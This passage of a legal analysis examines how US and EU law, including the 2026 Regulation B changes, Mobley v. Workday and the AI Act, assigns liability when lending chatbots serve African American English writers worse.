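The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued the CFPB over the new rule in a federal court in Washington in May 2026. According to NCLC, the group argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the Bureau's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The group did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

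On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit, in the federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule was in force by then. NCLC is one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the case as widening an ongoing legal battle.

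If either court sets the rule aside, the old wording will return, but that may not help borrowers harmed in the meantime. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender sued for an unintended gap in late 2026 would almost certainly rely on that defence.

### The clause on proxies

Disparate treatment is still unlawful. Under the current official commentary on Regulation B, a neutral criterion can amount to disparate treatment only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and is "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that trait.

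The Office of Legal Counsel accepts the same idea. It gives an example from a Supreme Court case, in which an employer targets workers with a certain pension status because it assumes they are older. An instruction to give shorter answers to people who write in AAE would also be unlawful if the lender chose it to deter Black customers.

The clause is much harder to apply when nobody told the model to treat AAE differently. A lender would argue that dialect isn't one of its criteria. The borrower could reply that dialect works as a criterion if changing only the dialect changes the answer, which a paired test can show. Even if a court agreed with her, she would still have to prove intent. The table applies the clause to six situations.

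| Situation | Does the clause cover it? |
|---|---|
| A manager has the chatbot give AAE writers shorter answers in order to attract fewer Black borrowers | Yes |
| A manager gives the same instruction only to save money on messages the chatbot often misreads | Probably not |
| Training has left the model less helpful to AAE writers, and the lender doesn't know | Probably not |
| The lender finds out and keeps the model because it wants fewer Black customers | Yes |
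| The lender finds out and keeps the model because a replacement would be expensive | Probably not |
| The lender adds points to AAE writers' applications so that more Black applicants qualify | Yes |

The fourth situation depends on the words "or applied", because a lender can buy an innocently designed model and still use it for an unlawful purpose. The last depends on the word "advantaging", which makes the clause a risk for lenders that try to correct a gap.

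The clause doesn't specify whose intention counts. The CFPB's explanation of the rule refers to neutral policies that creditors adopt as proxies, so the agency seems to have had the lender's intention in mind. Who is liable depends partly on whether a lender also answers for what its vendor or the model's developer intended.

### Budgeting advice as discouragement

The change to the discouragement rule matters most to people who have asked a lender a question but have not applied for credit. The old rule covered any statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying. The new rule covers a statement only if the lender "knows or should know" that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait.

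The CFPB describes this as a ban on statements of an intent to discriminate, but a lender can violate it without having that intent. Some lenders asked the Bureau to cover only statements whose effect the lender actually knew about, and it refused. A lender would almost certainly break the new rule if its chatbot told a retired customer not to bother applying, because the Bureau gives that statement as an example of a violation. Interview scripts that discourage people on a prohibited basis also remain unlawful, and a chatbot's instructions are much like a script.

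However, the Bureau says that encouraging consumers to find resources that develop their financial literacy does not count as discouragement, and the chatbot's budgeting advice in the car loan example is close to that. The borrower also saw only her own answer, which did not mention race, so she had no reason to think that the lender would turn her down for being Black.

The borrower can't overcome this problem by pointing to the better answer that the SAE writer received. Under the new commentary, encouraging one group does not discourage people who were not meant to receive the message. One commenter objected that this would end comparisons of how lenders treat different groups before they apply. The Bureau replied that Regulation B still covers discrimination at that stage. That is true of openly discriminatory statements, but a chatbot is more likely to give unequal help. The borrower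 would do better to show that she already counts as an applicant and then claim disparate treatment.

### Can a model's reaction count as intent?

Banks and colleagues argue that the law's test of intent becomes "unworkable, if not incoherent" when courts apply it to AI. In their example, a lender uses a model to predict who will default. The model isn't given applicants' race, but it learns from where they shop, bank and live, and these facts predict default partly because they are linked to race. Nobody at the lender intended the resulting racial gap, and the model can't intend anything.

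On this view, a borrower harmed by such a model needs a disparate impact claim, because disparate treatment was never meant to cover her problem. The CFPB has now removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so the regulation no longer supports that claim for car loans.

The opposing argument is that acting on a proxy for race is treating people by race, whatever the cause. If a loan officer gave less help to people who sounded Black, few judges would care whether he knew he was doing it. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), the federal appeals court in Boston held that a biased evaluation of an employee can be disparate treatment even when it comes from "unthinking stereotypes". The associations that Hofmann and colleagues found in older language models closely resemble such stereotypes.

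A passage in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court's decision on gay and transgender workers, also helps the borrower. The Court imagined a job application with a single box to tick if the applicant is Black or Catholic. An employer that rejected everyone who ticked the box would break the law even if it never learned any applicant's race or religion. So a lender can't escape liability merely because it doesn't know its customers' race or religion.

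Neither case involved software. The employer in *Bostock* chose the rule about the box, and a supervisor at Kodak wrote the evaluations, but no person writes the chatbot's answers. The borrower would have to persuade a court that a lender adopts a model's reactions as its own when it lets the model answer customers.

The Office of Legal Counsel would reject that argument because, in its view, ECOA applies only when the protected trait is "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision". But the borrower can use another part of its reasoning, that a decision made without regard to race would come out the same if the applicant's race were different. The borrower can test this by changing only the signals of race in a message. If the answer changes, race made a difference, though the office would still require that a person was aware of it.

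The strength of her claim therefore depends on what the model reacts to. Comparisons with Appalachian English and with SAE messages that mention race would help to show what that is. If the chatbot fails only when a question lacks the word "is", as Amazon's did, the failure is hard to call a reaction to race. In that case, Banks and colleagues are right that the borrower needs a disparate-impact claim.

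### What if the lender knows and does nothing?

If an audit shows a lender that its chatbot invites fewer AAE writers to apply, and the lender leaves the chatbot unchanged, it could, like Amazon, cite *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* to argue that it knew about the harm but did not intend it. In *Feeney*, Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on one exam but was ranked sixth on the list, behind five male veterans.

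The Supreme Court upheld the law. The legislators knew it would keep women out of the best jobs, but Feeney had not shown that they passed it "because of" that effect. A lender that keeps a flawed chatbot to save money would likewise say it acted only "in spite of" the harm.

The Court did add that when harm to a group is inevitable, a judge can draw a strong inference that it was intended. The inference failed in *Feeney* because a legitimate aim, helping veterans, explained the law. A lender has a much weaker answer if its only explanation is that it neglected to make the repair.

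A borrower could look for other signs of motive. The FTC's statement cites *Arlington Heights* (1977), in which the Supreme Court listed kinds of evidence that can reveal a hidden purpose, including the order of events, departures from normal practice, and what the decision-makers said at the time. If the lender usually repairs its chatbot within two weeks but left this fault alone for a year, that is a departure from normal practice. An email in which a manager welcomes the drop in applications from Black neighbourhoods would be stronger evidence.

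But *Feeney* concerned a neutral rule, and the lender's chatbot may not be neutral. A loan officer who gives Black customers less help because they are Black is committing disparate treatment, and a lender that learns of it can't defend itself by saying that it keeps him on in spite of the harm. The same would be true of a chatbot if a court accepted that its reaction to AAE is treatment by race. The lender's reasons for keeping the chatbot would then matter mainly for the size of the damages. If the fault is neutral, like the missing "is", the borrower has to meet the *Feeney* test.

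This gives lenders a reason not to test their chatbots, since a lender that has never tested for a gap can't have decided to keep it. ECOA's protection for voluntary self-tests is supposed to counter that incentive. The 2026 rule deleted "prospective applicant" from the list of those who may not obtain the results, and state attorneys general warned that this would make lenders less willing to test. The CFPB said it was only matching the wording of the Act. The warning is relevant to chatbots because most people who ask them about loans have not applied yet.

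### Home loans

A borrower who wants a mortgage can still argue disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. According to NCLC, the Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and other loans secured by a home. A customer who pays off her car with a home equity loan would therefore have a claim that she would not have with an ordinary car loan.

HUD has proposed to repeal the regulation that sets out what each side must prove in a disparate-impact case under the Fair Housing Act, but had not done so as of August 2026. Repeal would not abolish these claims, because they rest on the Act and on the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*. The larger risk for borrowers is that the Court might overrule that decision. The vote was 5 to 4, and three of the five justices in the majority have since left the Court.

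Kennedy's opinion also limited the claims. He wanted lower courts to require "robust causality", meaning proof that the defendant's own policy caused the gap. A paired test is good evidence of this. He also wanted courts to let defendants explain the valid interests behind a policy. A lender, for example, could say that its chatbot gives most customers faster answers.

The size of the gap may be a bigger problem for the borrower. With the customer shares assumed earlier, the invented test's 6-point gap between dialects shrinks to 1.7 points between Black customers and others. A judge might think that too small to rule against the lender. The borrower's best reply would be that the lender can fix the chatbot at little cost.

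### State law

Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, and some of these laws cover unintended effects in car loans and credit cards too. The CFPB's reading of ECOA does not bind a state court interpreting its own state's law.

| Law | Covers an ordinary car loan? | Must someone prove intent? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it | Yes | Yes |
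| Fair Housing Act | No | No |
| New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination | Yes | No |
| Massachusetts consumer protection law, as the attorney general applies it | Yes | No |
| California's Unruh Civil Rights Act | Yes | Yes |
| California's fair housing law | No | No |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Yes, for lending decisions | No |

New Jersey offers the clearest route. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover credit and address automated decision tools. A borrower there could use the 400 pairs much as she could have under the old Regulation B.

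In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its lending model. The attorney general alleged that the model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested the model for such effects. A lender would be open to a similar complaint if its chatbot responded worse to African American English and the lender had never tested for that.

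California law offers limited help against unintentional discrimination in car loans. Its Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses of all kinds, but the state's supreme court has held that a plaintiff must generally prove intentional discrimination. The state's fair housing law covers unintended effects, but only in housing and home loans.

The Unruh Act gives plaintiffs one advantage that federal law does not, because it names "primary language" as a protected trait. A Spanish speaker whom a lender deliberately served worse would not have to prove that language was a proxy for national origin. The Act doesn't require businesses to offer services in other languages. An AAE speaker could argue that her dialect is her primary language, but the lender would reply that her primary language is English.

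Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further, as written, than other states' laws. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful differences in impact, when AI plays a substantial part in lending and other important decisions. Protected traits included limited proficiency in English. A chatbot that only answers questions was largely exempt if its terms of use prohibited discriminatory content, so the Act would have done little for the borrower who got budgeting advice. Only the attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and debated replacing it, so the law now in force may differ from the 2024 text.

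### Federal attempts to override the states

In his April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability, President Trump also told officials to explore whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it, as Banks and colleagues note. In a second order, in December 2025, he criticised Colorado's AI Act by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

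An executive order can't repeal a state law. The federal government has to persuade Congress to override the law, or persuade a court that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In lending, a conflict with federal law is difficult to argue because ECOA preserves state laws that give applicants greater protection. The FTC states that its policy on disparate impact does not override state or local law.

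National banks have more protection from state officials than other lenders do, but state officials can still bring some discrimination cases against them. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could sue national banks to enforce the state's fair lending law, though he could not demand their records on his own authority.

The constitutional argument is the more serious threat. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its opinion on hiring that the federal government may not pressure employers into decisions based on race. A lender could make the same argument against a state law that requires it to watch for racial gaps. Accepting that argument would be a major departure from *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims as long as courts kept them within limits.

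### Is correcting for dialect itself discrimination?

A lender that fixes its chatbot to serve AAE writers better could face a complaint from people who don't write in AAE. Banks and colleagues warn that the Supreme Court's insistence on colour-blind decisions threatens even voluntary efforts to make AI fair. They point out that a model can reproduce racial gaps without anyone considering race, but choosing between models to reduce those gaps requires considering it. Courts could therefore scrutinise efforts to reduce racial gaps more strictly than the gaps themselves.

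A challenger would cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because almost no Black candidates would have qualified. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

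A lender's risk depends on what it changes. Training the chatbot to understand "How I apply to refinance it?" helps anyone who leaves out a word, whatever their race, without disadvantaging SAE writers or other customers. A challenger would therefore have trouble finding anyone the change had harmed. The lender also doesn't need to know any customer's race, because it can test the change by sending the same request in both dialects.

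A lender takes more legal risk if it chooses between two equally accurate models because one has a smaller racial gap, since race is then a reason for the choice. The passage in *Ricci* about designing a test supports the lender if it chooses before using either model on real applicants. The lender would be safer still if it compared the models on whether they give the same answer to the same request in different dialects, and recorded that consistency as its aim.

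Adding points to applications written in AAE would probably be unlawful. If the lender did it to approve more Black applicants, it would be using dialect as a proxy with the intention of advantaging them, which the new clause forbids. Extra points would also be a poor remedy for an AAE writer whose message the chatbot misread, because the lender would still be considering the wrong facts.

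## Who is liable: the Workday case and what it means for lenders

A borrower with a valid discrimination claim has to decide which company to sue. The lender, the chatbot's vendor and the model's developer could each blame the others. The best-known US lawsuit on this problem, *Mobley v. Workday*, is about hiring.

### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied from 2017 for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applications, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

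Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023. A judge dismissed his first complaint but let him revise it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the revised complaint in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

| Mobley's theory | Ruling in July 2024 |
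|---|---|
| As the employers' agent, Workday caused a disparate impact by race, age and disability | May proceed |
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed |
| Workday intended to discriminate by race and age | Dismissed, but Mobley may ask to restore it if he finds evidence of intent |
| Workday helped employers break California law | Dismissed, with permission to revise |

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling settled only which claims the law allows. Mobley's record of rejections was enough to let the case proceed, but it would be weak proof at trial. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, that plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said the software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. That is about one offer for every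 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, roughly one in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would get no offer, or several hundred in a million.

### How a software vendor becomes an agent

The federal employment laws bind employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor is an agent if the employer has handed it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. Rejecting applicants is such a job, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software did it.

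Workday's use of software instead of people made no difference. Lin compared the case with an earlier one in which an outside administrator was liable for calculating pensions in a way that paid women less. That administrator should not be able to escape liability by selling the employer a program that does the same calculation.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would be liable for it, then, unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

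The reasoning covers only vendors whose products play a part in the choice. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent. Neither is an email provider that delivers the rejections.

Workday's products fall between those examples and a fully automatic rejection. One compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday says it recommends nobody and employers decide. Lin later answered that software can take part in a decision without making it alone, so a "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend.

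Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling. Workday argued that the phrase "any agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. The Ninth Circuit had read the phrase that way for individual supervisors. Judge Lin reasonably distinguished supervisors from large outside companies, but an appeals court could disagree.

### The theories that failed

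Under these laws, an employment agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley found the job postings himself, and Workday's software screened him only after he had applied. Lin therefore dismissed for good the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

The claim of intentional discrimination failed because Mobley argued only that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, which is not enough under Ninth Circuit precedent. The claim that Workday had helped employers to discriminate failed because it required Workday to know that a particular employer was breaking the law, and Mobley had not identified such an employer.

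### A nationwide group in 2025

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim. The group covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and did not get a recommendation. Three conditions define that last part:

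1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

The group excludes applicants whom the software screened only on criteria the employer chose, because Workday would then be in the same position as the spreadsheet maker.

Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that the figure ignored the limits in the group's definition, and that widespread discrimination would be no reason to keep people uninformed. Members don't have to show they were qualified for the jobs to get an order stopping the practice, because their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. But their qualifications may matter when they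 claim money.

### What happened in 2026

In March, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had held the opposite, so this part of the case is vulnerable on appeal. Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

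In June, Lin let claims under California's employment law go ahead, even for applicants who lived outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. A plaintiff doesn't have to first prove that the employer broke the law. Lin also allowed one woman's claim that the software used employment gaps from medical leave as a proxy for disability.

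The plaintiffs asked in September to turn the case into a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of them. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

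The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the features discriminate, because most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence. The plaintiffs need to know whether the gap between older and younger applicants was wider where the features were on. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. A borrower alleging race discrimination would face the same difficulty, because car lenders generally may not ask about race. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

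### The lender

The lender is the easiest company to hold responsible for its chatbot because it is a creditor under ECOA, which covers its dealings with applicants no matter who wrote the software. In a 2024 joint statement published by the Department of Justice, federal agencies noted the CFPB's position that using complex or opaque technology for a credit decision is no defence. Employers are in a similar position. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says the EEOC holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes.

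In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice to a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this, finding the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to compensate him.

Massachusetts's 2025 settlement with Earnest is the closest lending example. Earnest's model used a college default rate published by the US Department of Education, and Earnest was answerable for using the figure even though it had not created it. The attorney general also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card. Earnest agreed to test its models for unfair effects, set up a team to oversee them and report to the state.

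No court ruled on the allegations, and Earnest's model decided who got loans, whereas the chatbot in the car loan example only gives advice.

The lender's liability is harder to determine when a vendor deliberately makes its chatbot discourage Black customers without telling the lender. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that ordinary agency rules apply under the Fair Housing Act, so a company is generally liable for discrimination by its employees and agents. A borrower could argue that the same rule applies under ECOA, and could also cite the 1994 policy statement, in which the agencies took a similar view of a rogue loan officer. But an agent normally works under the control of the company it represents, and the lender would argue that it had only bought a product from an independent company.

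### The vendor

Lin's reasoning doesn't transfer directly to lending, because ECOA's definition of a creditor doesn't mention agents. It covers anyone who regularly extends credit or arranges for others to extend it. Regulation B spells this out in two parts:

- A creditor is anyone who, in the ordinary course of business, regularly participates in credit decisions, including decisions about terms.
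- For the bans on discrimination and discouragement only, a creditor is also anyone who regularly refers applicants or prospective applicants to creditors, or selects creditors for them.

The first part can cover vendors much as "any agent" does. If a vendor's software scores borrowers and lenders usually follow the score, the vendor would struggle to argue that it takes no part in the decision. If the lender writes the eligibility rules and the software only applies them, the vendor resembles the spreadsheet maker.

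The chatbot in the car loan example is a closer case. It sends some people the application link and others a lesson on budgeting, though it doesn't approve or reject anyone. A loan officer used to make that choice, so a judge who followed Lin might say that the lender had delegated part of its traditional job. The vendor would reply that Regulation B requires participation in a credit decision, and there is no decision until someone applies. That is the more natural reading of the first part.

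The borrower could try the second part instead. The official commentary's examples of businesses that refer applicants are estate agents, car dealers and home builders, which bring customers to a lender. The borrower was already on the lender's website when she started using the chatbot, so the vendor also has a good argument here, similar to the one that defeated the claim that Workday was an employment agency. That argument would be weaker if the vendor ran one chatbot for many lenders and passed customers between them.

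Under Regulation B, a vendor that counts as a creditor isn't liable for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved in the transaction. This rule protects the vendor if the lender's staff discriminate after the chatbot has passed on an application, but not if the vendor itself discriminates.

### The model developer and the general assistant

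A developer that only supplies a model to the vendor is furthest from the borrower and may not know that the lender exists. Like the email provider in Lin's example, it supplies a general tool and plays no part in choosing among customers, so it probably isn't a creditor under either part of the definition. The comparison is imperfect, because an email program delivers any message unchanged, while the model may itself respond worse to African American English (AAE).

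The developer's position changes if it runs its own assistant that people ask where to borrow. Suppose a borrower types, "Who got the best rate to refinance my car?" and gets the names of three high-cost lenders, while someone who asks in Standard American English (SAE) gets three credit unions. The assistant has arguably selected "creditors to whom requests for credit may be made", in the words of Regulation B.

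The developer would object that a newspaper also names lenders, and nobody calls a newspaper a creditor. The businesses in the commentary's examples take applications or choose a lender for a particular customer. Whether the assistant is more like them than like a newspaper depends on what it does:

| What the assistant does | Does the developer count as a referrer? |
|---|---|
| Explains what refinancing is | No |
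| Names several lenders in reply to a question | Doubtful |
| Picks lenders to suit the user's income and credit score | Arguably |
| Earns a fee when the user applies through its link | Probably |
| Fills in the application and sends it to a lender | Almost certainly |

Regulation B doesn't require a fee, but a fee would help show that referring borrowers is part of the developer's ordinary business. The developer may easily meet the "regularly" requirement, since a tiny share of a popular assistant's conversations could amount to thousands of referrals a day. But judges no longer defer to the agency's reading of the Act, so the developer could also argue that naming a lender is not "arranging" credit.

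If a credit union the assistant recommends turns away Black applicants, the developer is liable only if it knew or had reasonable notice of that practice. The notice rule doesn't apply when the assistant itself sends AAE writers to worse lenders, but the borrower would still have to prove that this was disparate treatment because of race.

### Landlords and tenant screening

Housing law reaches vendors more easily because the Fair Housing Act's main ban doesn't specify who must obey it. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher that would have paid much of the rent. The property manager turned her down because SafeRent's software gave her too low a score. She and others claimed that the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic voucher holders by counting old debts but ignoring the vouchers.

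SafeRent argued that it was not the landlord and made no housing decisions. The Justice Department told the court that the Fair Housing Act applies to companies that screen tenants with algorithms, and in 2023 the judge let the disparate-impact claim proceed. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to five years of limits on how it scores voucher holders.

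In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, decided after a trial in 2023, another judge rejected Fair Housing Act claims against a company whose software flagged applicants' criminal records, because the landlord chose the criteria and made the decision. The plaintiffs appealed. This ruling is compatible with the one in *Workday* if liability depends on the distinction Lin drew between a vendor using its own judgement and following a client's instructions.

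In a similar case in Illinois, Open Communities, a fair-housing group, sued a property manager and the vendor of its chatbot in 2023, alleging that the chatbot told renters with vouchers not to apply. The parties settled. A renter who received worse answers because she wrote in African American English could sue both companies in the same way.

Mortgage lending falls under a separate section of the Act, which covers companies whose business includes making, buying or brokering home loans. A chatbot vendor could argue that its business includes none of these, so a mortgage borrower may have an easier case against the lender than against the vendor.

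### Contracts that shift the cost

The lender and the vendor can agree on who pays if a borrower wins, but she can still collect from any company that is liable to her.

These clauses also protect a lender less than they seem to. Suppose the vendor charges $60,000 a year and the contract limits its liability to one year's fees. If the lender settles a case for $2.5 million, as Earnest did, it recovers 2.4% of that amount from the vendor.

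Some courts may refuse to enforce a vendor's promise to cover a lender's whole loss. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a property company that had built flats in breach of federal rules on access for disabled people tried to recover the cost from its architect. The federal appeals court in Richmond rejected the claim because a company that could pass on its entire liability would have less reason to obey the law. A court could raise the same objection if a lender tried to make its chatbot vendor pay for an ECOA violation.

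A lender would gain more from a contract that helps it find the problem early, such as one requiring the vendor to allow paired tests, keep logs and give notice before changing the model. Vendors may also need such terms. Workday's contracts generally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order, which must make it harder to check how its tools treat different groups.

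### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. A company that runs an online service can't be treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". But anyone who helps create or develop the information, even in part, counts as a provider of it.

The Ninth Circuit applied this distinction in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the website was not protected for those questions, because it had written them, but was protected for what users typed in a box for extra comments. The website eventually won because the court later held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover the choice of a flatmate.

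A chatbot's budgeting advice is more like the website's questions than its users' comments, because no third party wrote it and the company that runs the chatbot also wrote its instructions. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the protection would not cover AI-generated text, though a remark at a hearing has no legal force.

The lender might answer that the vendor or the developer is the "other" provider, since Section 230 also protects users of online services. The borrower can reply that the lender presents the answers to its customers as its own, and that her claim is about unequal treatment by a creditor, not the publication of something harmful. Section 230 is more useful to a company whose general assistant displays a lender's own advertisement word for word.

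### "Nobody foresaw this"

All three companies could truthfully say that they never expected the chatbot to treat AAE differently. Banks and colleagues point out that as systems become more complex, developers and deployers may struggle to predict or explain the disparities those systems produce.

Suing a vendor as a lender's agent doesn't remove the need to prove intent. In Lin's hypothetical about historically Black colleges, the vendor knew what its tool did, so a plaintiff could show intent by suing the vendor. If nobody knew, suing the vendor only adds another defendant without intent. Mobley's case has survived because employment law allows disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent. Regulation B no longer allows them, so a car-loan borrower who brought a similar case would probably lose for lack of intent, even if the court accepted that the vendor was a creditor.

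The defence fails where intent doesn't matter, as in a mortgage case under the Fair Housing Act or a car-loan case under New Jersey law. It is also weaker against a discouragement claim, because the rule against discouragement covers what a lender "should know".

Regulation B excuses some clerical and electronic errors if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them and corrects them on discovery. This exception covers duties such as sending rejection notices and keeping records, but not the ban on discrimination.

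Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The rule does not cover lenders.

### Provider and deployer in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out each company's duties in advance instead of leaving a court to decide who is responsible after someone is harmed. It classes AI used to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Software that produced a score like the one in the Finnish case would be covered if it met the Act's definition of AI.

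| Company | Main duties for high-risk credit scoring |
|---|---|
| Provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) | Manage risks, check the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the system, allow for human oversight, and assess whether the system complies before selling it |
| Deployer (usually the lender) | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, tell customers about it, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use |

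The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. That date may no longer hold, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposed delay did not cover the duty to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, which was due to apply from August 2026. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to inform companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits.

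A chatbot that only explains how to refinance is probably not high-risk, because it doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness. But if a lender starts using a general assistant to assess creditworthiness, the lender can become the provider and take on the longer list of duties. A US lender's role doesn't change automatically when it repurposes a model.

A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't give the borrower compensation, so she would still need to sue under discrimination law.

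A European data protection ruling resembles Lin's. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. Schufa said that the bank had made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. If the court had agreed with Schufa, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and Schufa would not have counted as making the decision.

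### Claims and defences by party

Except in the last row, the table covers US law.

| Party | Legal basis | What the claimant must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, car loan | ECOA | She is an applicant, and the lender treated her worse because of race | The model reacted to wording, and nobody intended it |
| Lender, mortgage | Fair Housing Act | The chatbot causes an unjustified racial gap | The gap is small, or the chatbot serves a valid interest |
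| Vendor of a lender's chatbot | Regulation B's definition of a creditor | The vendor regularly participates in credit decisions or refers applicants, and discriminated because of race | The lender decides, and customers find the lender themselves |
| Developer that only supplies the model | Regulation B's definition of a creditor | The developer has a role in credit decisions or referrals | It took no part in the transaction |
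| Developer whose assistant recommends lenders | Regulation B's rule on referrals | It regularly refers borrowers, and it discriminated or had notice that the lender did | It gives general information |
| Tenant-screening vendor | Fair Housing Act | Its scores cause an unjustified racial gap | The landlord set the criteria and decided |
| Hiring-software vendor | Federal employment laws, as the employer's agent | The employer delegated screening to it, and the software has a disparate impact | Employers make every decision |
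| Provider or deployer of credit scoring in the EU | AI Act, enforced by regulators | The company broke one of its listed duties | The system doesn't assess creditworthiness, or the duty doesn't apply yet |
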